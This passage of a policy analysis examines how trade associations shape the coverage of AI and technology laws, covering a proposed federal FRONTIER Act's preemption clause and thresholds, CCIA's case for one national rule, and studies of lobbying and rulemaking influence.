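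| AI company with $4 billion in revenue each year and $20 billion in AI spending over three years | Main duties | Large developers' duties, plus assessments by a licensed outside body at least every six months |

The spending test addresses one criticism of the $500 million threshold, that it lets a well-funded start-up avoid the main duties until it earns money. There is no record of who proposed the test.

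The bill imposes no duties on deployers, such as a bank that uses a frontier model to answer customers, and states can still regulate them. Colorado's 2026 act would probably survive, including its duties for developers, because the preemption clause concerns only catastrophic risk. The clause stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about such risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets.

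The bill has no general exemption for open models. It treats publishing a model's parameters as deployment and gives their release as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. It also repeats SB 53's unclear wording on whether a company that adapts an open model must count the compute from someone else's original training run.

The requirements are somewhat lighter for government use, but a developer that sells to the government is still covered. As in California, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons can delay publishing its report on the model if it sends the report to the Commerce Department first. States keep control over how their agencies buy and use AI.

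The preemption clause protects many more companies than the duties cover. Its definition of a developer has no threshold and includes anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that is only a deployer. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have no duties under the federal act, and no state could require it to report on catastrophic risks.

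That gap could grow, because the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as those above the threshold, neither the Commerce Department nor a state could extend these duties to its developer without a new act of Congress. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold.

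Large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, but ARI, a group that campaigns on AI policy, pointed out that preemption would start immediately. It also objected that the new clause never expires, whereas the June draft had a three-year limit, and that courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

The clearest credit for the narrower preemption goes to groups like ARI, not to trade associations. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the sponsors had addressed some concerns that public interest groups raised about the June draft. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office described the bill as the product of seven weeks of stakeholder feedback. The office's *What They're Saying* quotes praise from AI safety groups, policy institutes and organisations that promote outside verification of AI companies, but includes no trade association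 for AI developers. Bullock, who had criticised the June draft, now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

### CCIA's case for one national rule

CCIA wants a single federal standard, and its main argument is cost. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress preempted state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law.

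The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the value of the FRONTIER Act's clause, which targets a few laws on catastrophic risk. Companies that put off using AI because of state rules on hiring or lending would gain nothing from that clause.

CCIA has also opposed individual state bills. It testified against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, in March 2026, and on 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill, which, among other things, requires employers that announce mass layoffs to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave that requirement in place, because the requirement applies to employers as users of AI.

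### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary of the bill that changes its preemption clause. The July text would have barred states from requiring more of developers on catastrophic risk than federal law does. Under the new version, federal law sets a minimum, and more protective state laws survive.

The July text would have removed the hypothetical retail group's duty under SB 53 to publish a safety framework, and federal law would not have replaced it. A federal floor could restore that duty, but only if SB 53 counts as more protective than the federal bill. SB 53 is stricter than the bill for the retail group but less strict for the largest AI companies. The sponsors could compare the two as a whole or company by company, and that choice could change the result for the retail group. They had not released the full text by 29 November.

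The change is a setback for CCIA, since companies could still face different rules in each state. Democrats will have a majority in the next House, which may have made Trahan less willing to offer industry a uniform standard. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before it lapses in January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January.

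## What studies of many bills and rules show about industry influence

The ten disputes traced so far, from the 1994 wiretap law to the FRONTIER Act, all involved open argument about coverage. They show how associations try to change a definition, but not how often they succeed, because the sample leaves out bills that nobody fought over and many requests that legislators ignored. Political scientists avoid this problem by following many randomly chosen issues at once.

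Big lobbying fights are unusual. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech 2001) used more than 19,000 federal lobbying reports to study 137 randomly chosen issues. The median issue involved 15 interest groups, but eight issues involved more than 300 each. The most heavily lobbied 5 percent of issues accounted for more than 45 percent of the lobbying, and the least lobbied half for less than 3 percent. California's frontier AI bills, which drew coalitions of opponents, resemble the most heavily lobbied issues. The bank exemption in Illinois's biometric law, which passed the House without a question, is more like the issues in the least lobbied half.

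Relying on published histories creates a similar problem. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), historians of federal policy often credit major changes to advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, and less often to businesses and trade associations, which are far more numerous. Advocacy groups may have had more influence on those changes. But histories of major changes rarely discuss who got a definition reworded, and an association that got one reworded may prefer not to publicize it.

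### Ninety-eight issues over four years

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the most extensive study of Washington lobbying. The researchers sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to those that lobbied most, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They identified 214 "sides", or groups of people who wanted the same outcome, and followed every issue for about four years.

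Most of the lobbying for change failed. Policy was the same on 68 of the 98 issues after two years. After four years, it was the same on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27.

Money was a poor predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won on 47 percent. *Lobbying and Policy Change* estimates that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. One reason is that rich and poor groups often joined the same side. Another is that well-funded campaigns tended to provoke well-funded opponents, so large imbalances arose on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy who had a large advantage in resources kept that policy on six of seven issues, while challengers with a large advantage won some change on five of twelve.

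The president's position mattered more than money. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the twelve issues where the administration pushed for change, but on only one of the eighteen where it defended existing policy.

Because most proposals fail, an association that opposes a new rule starts with an advantage. Those odds alone may explain why facial recognition bills failed in 17 states, as the Security Industry Association announced in 2021. An association that wants an exemption from an existing law starts at a disadvantage because it needs a proposal to pass, and all eleven Illinois biometric bills of 2021 stalled.

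Baumgartner and colleagues scored each side as getting all, some or none of what it wanted, but did not measure which companies a rule covers. One of their indexes considered "the scope of government authority", meaning how far the government's powers reach, not who must obey a rule. CalChamber's coalition opposed California's SB 53, which became law, so this method would score the coalition as a loser or, at best, a partial winner. It would not separately record the fivefold rise in the revenue threshold.

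The sample also leans towards Congress, so it may undercount lawsuits and minor agency rules. The success of existing policy partly reflects earlier lobbying, since a group that won its exemption years ago only has to stop others from removing it.

### Business comments on agency rules

Agency rules are easier to study than bills. US agencies usually publish a draft, invite written comments and then publish a final text, so researchers can compare what people asked for with what changed.

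Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes a companion study of 40 rules from four agencies and almost 1,500 comments. Human coders read each comment, noted the main changes it requested, and compared the draft rule with the final one. The final rules tended to move in the direction the comments favoured, and they often included specific changes interest groups had recommended. Agencies responded less to these groups when Congress had given clear instructions. A law that spells out who it covers should therefore leave an agency less room to accommodate an association than a law that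 lets the agency decide, such as the 1994 wiretap law with its replacement clause.

Of these studies, the one of 40 rules comes closest to measuring changes in scope, because it compares dated requests with two versions of each rule. But its coders measured policy changes in general, so a later deadline could count as much as a new exemption. Its results are also a large collection of matches, the weakest grade of attribution.

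Other researchers doubt that comments matter so much. Some have found few major changes after a draft appears, and argue that groups have more influence before then. Yackee describes research on 36 Department of Transportation rules that supports part of this argument. People who commented before the department published a draft seemed to shape what it proposed and to prevent some rules they did not want.

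Lobbying can also work late in the rulemaking process. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the president's Office of Management and Budget and found that lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rules. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. In related work, Haeder and Yackee found that the content of rules lobbied at this stage between 2005 and 2011 changed by 18 percent on average.

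That percentage is a poor measure of changes in coverage. An agency could rewrite a fifth of a rule without changing who must follow it, or exempt most of an industry by adding the five words "with 50 or more employees." The office also did not review rules from independent agencies such as the FCC, so this research would not have covered the extension of the wiretap law to broadband.

### When agreement among businesses helps

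A study of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce by the political scientist Mark Smith suggests that associations do not do best on issues that unite all businesses. Baumgartner and colleagues report that Smith found the chamber largely unable to get what it wanted. It could take a strong position only on issues that united its varied members, such as health costs or workplace safety, and those issues also tended to unite unions, consumer groups and environmentalists against it.

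*Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the same 98 issues and found that business had a clear advantage on the relatively few issues where nobody opposed it, such as funding for army helicopters. Citizen groups without opponents did not have the same advantage, because policymakers usually ignored them.

When business did face opposition, it had no general advantage over citizen groups. It was less likely than they were to achieve its goals, according to the paper's abstract. In a summary for the politics website Good Authority, four of the researchers instead describe the two as equally successful overall, with business doing worse under President Clinton and equally well after the election of George W. Bush.

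Requests to change who a rule covers often go unopposed. An exemption for one trade usually does little harm to other businesses, and the people who lose protection may not notice. Utilities won an exemption from Florida's drone law within weeks, and the House sponsor of the Illinois biometric law knew of no opposition to its exemptions. If the finding about unopposed business applies to wording as well as funding, associations may succeed more often with small exemptions than in the large fights that make news. None of these studies tested that. Uncontested exemptions are also the hardest to attribute, because legislators have little reason to explain a change that nobody disputes.

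Allies from outside business can also help, though not always. Drug companies and AIDS activists, usually opponents, jointly asked for more money for AIDS drugs and got it. Telephone companies recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican Americans to help persuade Congress to abolish a 3 percent tax on calls, but failed. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that comments on agency rules have more effect when they come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure on agencies, adds that coalitions do better when more members of Congress support them, and that legislators side disproportionately with coalitions led by business.

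An association's members have to decide what it will lobby for before it can unite with anyone else. Egerod and colleagues found that 733 of the 1,695 US business associations they tracked registered to lobby the federal government at some point between 1998 and 2019. When a firm that lobbied on its own joined an association's board, the association became more likely to lobby, but only if a few members dominated its governance. These findings cover whether associations lobby, but not what they ask for or whether they get it. They do suggest that the associations in the ten cases are unusually active.

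### AI bills and AI lobbyists

One of two large-scale studies of AI lobbying and legislation, by Pham and colleagues, compared 1,804 bills with three model bills and found few close matches. Twelve bills resembled the template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine resembled one linked to Workday, and four resembled one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model laws for state legislators. The nine bills resembling the Workday-linked template were all state bills. Their number peaked in 2024 and fell in early 2025, perhaps partly because of critical news coverage and campaigning against the template.

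The totals probably understate how often bills borrowed the wording that determines who is covered. A legislator who copied only Workday's definition of a regulated system might take two or three sentences, well below the ten that the study required. The study also used only the latest version of each bill, so it would miss template wording that a committee had already removed. The Record had earlier linked six state bills to the Workday template, and one of those bills, Connecticut's SB 2, did not reach the study's threshold.

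Pham and colleagues also mapped how definitions depend on one another, drawing an arrow from each defined term to every other term its definition uses. In the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, a federal bill with 60 defined terms, "covered data" appears in the definitions of 26 others. An association that narrowed that definition would narrow much of the bill. The map shows where an edit would have the most effect, but not whether anyone made such an edit.

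The other study, Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, counts lobbyists using federal disclosure forms from 2019 to 2023. The number of organisations lobbying on AI and related subjects, such as self-driving cars, rose from 272 in 2022 to 566 in 2023. Those 566 reported 3,410 lobbyists, a total that counts each person once per client and represents 2,136 individuals. Corporations and business-aligned associations hired 85 percent of the 3,410. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 81.

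Technology companies accounted for only about a fifth of the lobbyists. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and retailers also hired lobbyists, and many of these organisations would be deployers rather than developers under an AI law. More lobbyists approached the White House than any federal agency, which makes sense if the president's position matters as much as the evidence from the 98 issues suggests.

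Public Citizen concludes that corporate interests probably have a disproportionate influence on AI law, but counts of lobbyists cannot show that. They do not record what anyone asked for, and they add together companies on opposite sides of a question. Spending figures cannot show it either, because the $957 million that groups lobbying on AI spent on federal lobbying in 2023 covers every issue they lobbied on.

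### What a test of coverage would need

Suppose an association asks for a 50-employee threshold in a proposed rule and gets it. The studies would capture very different parts of that event:

| Study | What would appear in its data |
|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | Whether the association's side got all, some or none of what it wanted overall |
| The 40-rule study that Yackee describes | The request and the change, if the association commented on an agency rule and this was one of its main requests |
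| Haeder and Yackee | That the rule changed during the president's review, if the change came then |
| Pham and colleagues | The final wording, without the earlier version |
| Public Citizen | That the association hired lobbyists |

A better test would start with bills chosen regardless of whether anyone fought over them. The 319 AI bills that Pham and colleagues classed as consumer protection would be a sensible source, because they put duties on developers and deployers. Researchers would collect every version of each bill and record each change to the definitions, exemptions, thresholds and updating powers. Separately, they would collect every dated letter and list each request, including those that failed. The people coding the changes should not see the letters, or they may find matches because they expect them.

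Studies of influence need to count failed requests because an association often asks for many things at once. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a list of product laws moved out of the EU AI Act's direct rules, but legislators moved only machinery. Looking at machinery alone would make the association seem far more successful than it was. The requests studied also need to be specific, since almost any edit could satisfy a request to "narrow the definition".

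The test would then need to compare bills with and without a request. Suppose an association requested a small-business exemption on 100 bills and nobody requested one on 100 similar bills. If legislators added the exemption to 30 of the first group and 24 of the second, the requests would explain only about six of the 30. Even that estimate could be too high. Baumgartner and colleagues found that groups commit resources partly according to their chances of success, so an association may write mostly to sponsors who already seem willing.

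The way some states publish bills also makes drafts hard to compare. Pham and colleagues describe states that publish bills only as PDF files. Software that reads these files can lose the crossed-out text that marks a deletion. Some states also use the same markings for changes to existing law and changes to an earlier draft. Pham and colleagues propose that legislatures adopt the version-control software that programmers use, which would let anyone compare any two drafts.

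Private requests would still be missing, including any made before a bill's first draft. The federal facial recognition bill of 2019 already exempted security applications when its sponsors introduced it, so comparing later versions could not explain the exemption. Legislatures could fill part of this gap by requiring lobbyists to report their private meetings on a bill, as the FCC does for its own proceedings.
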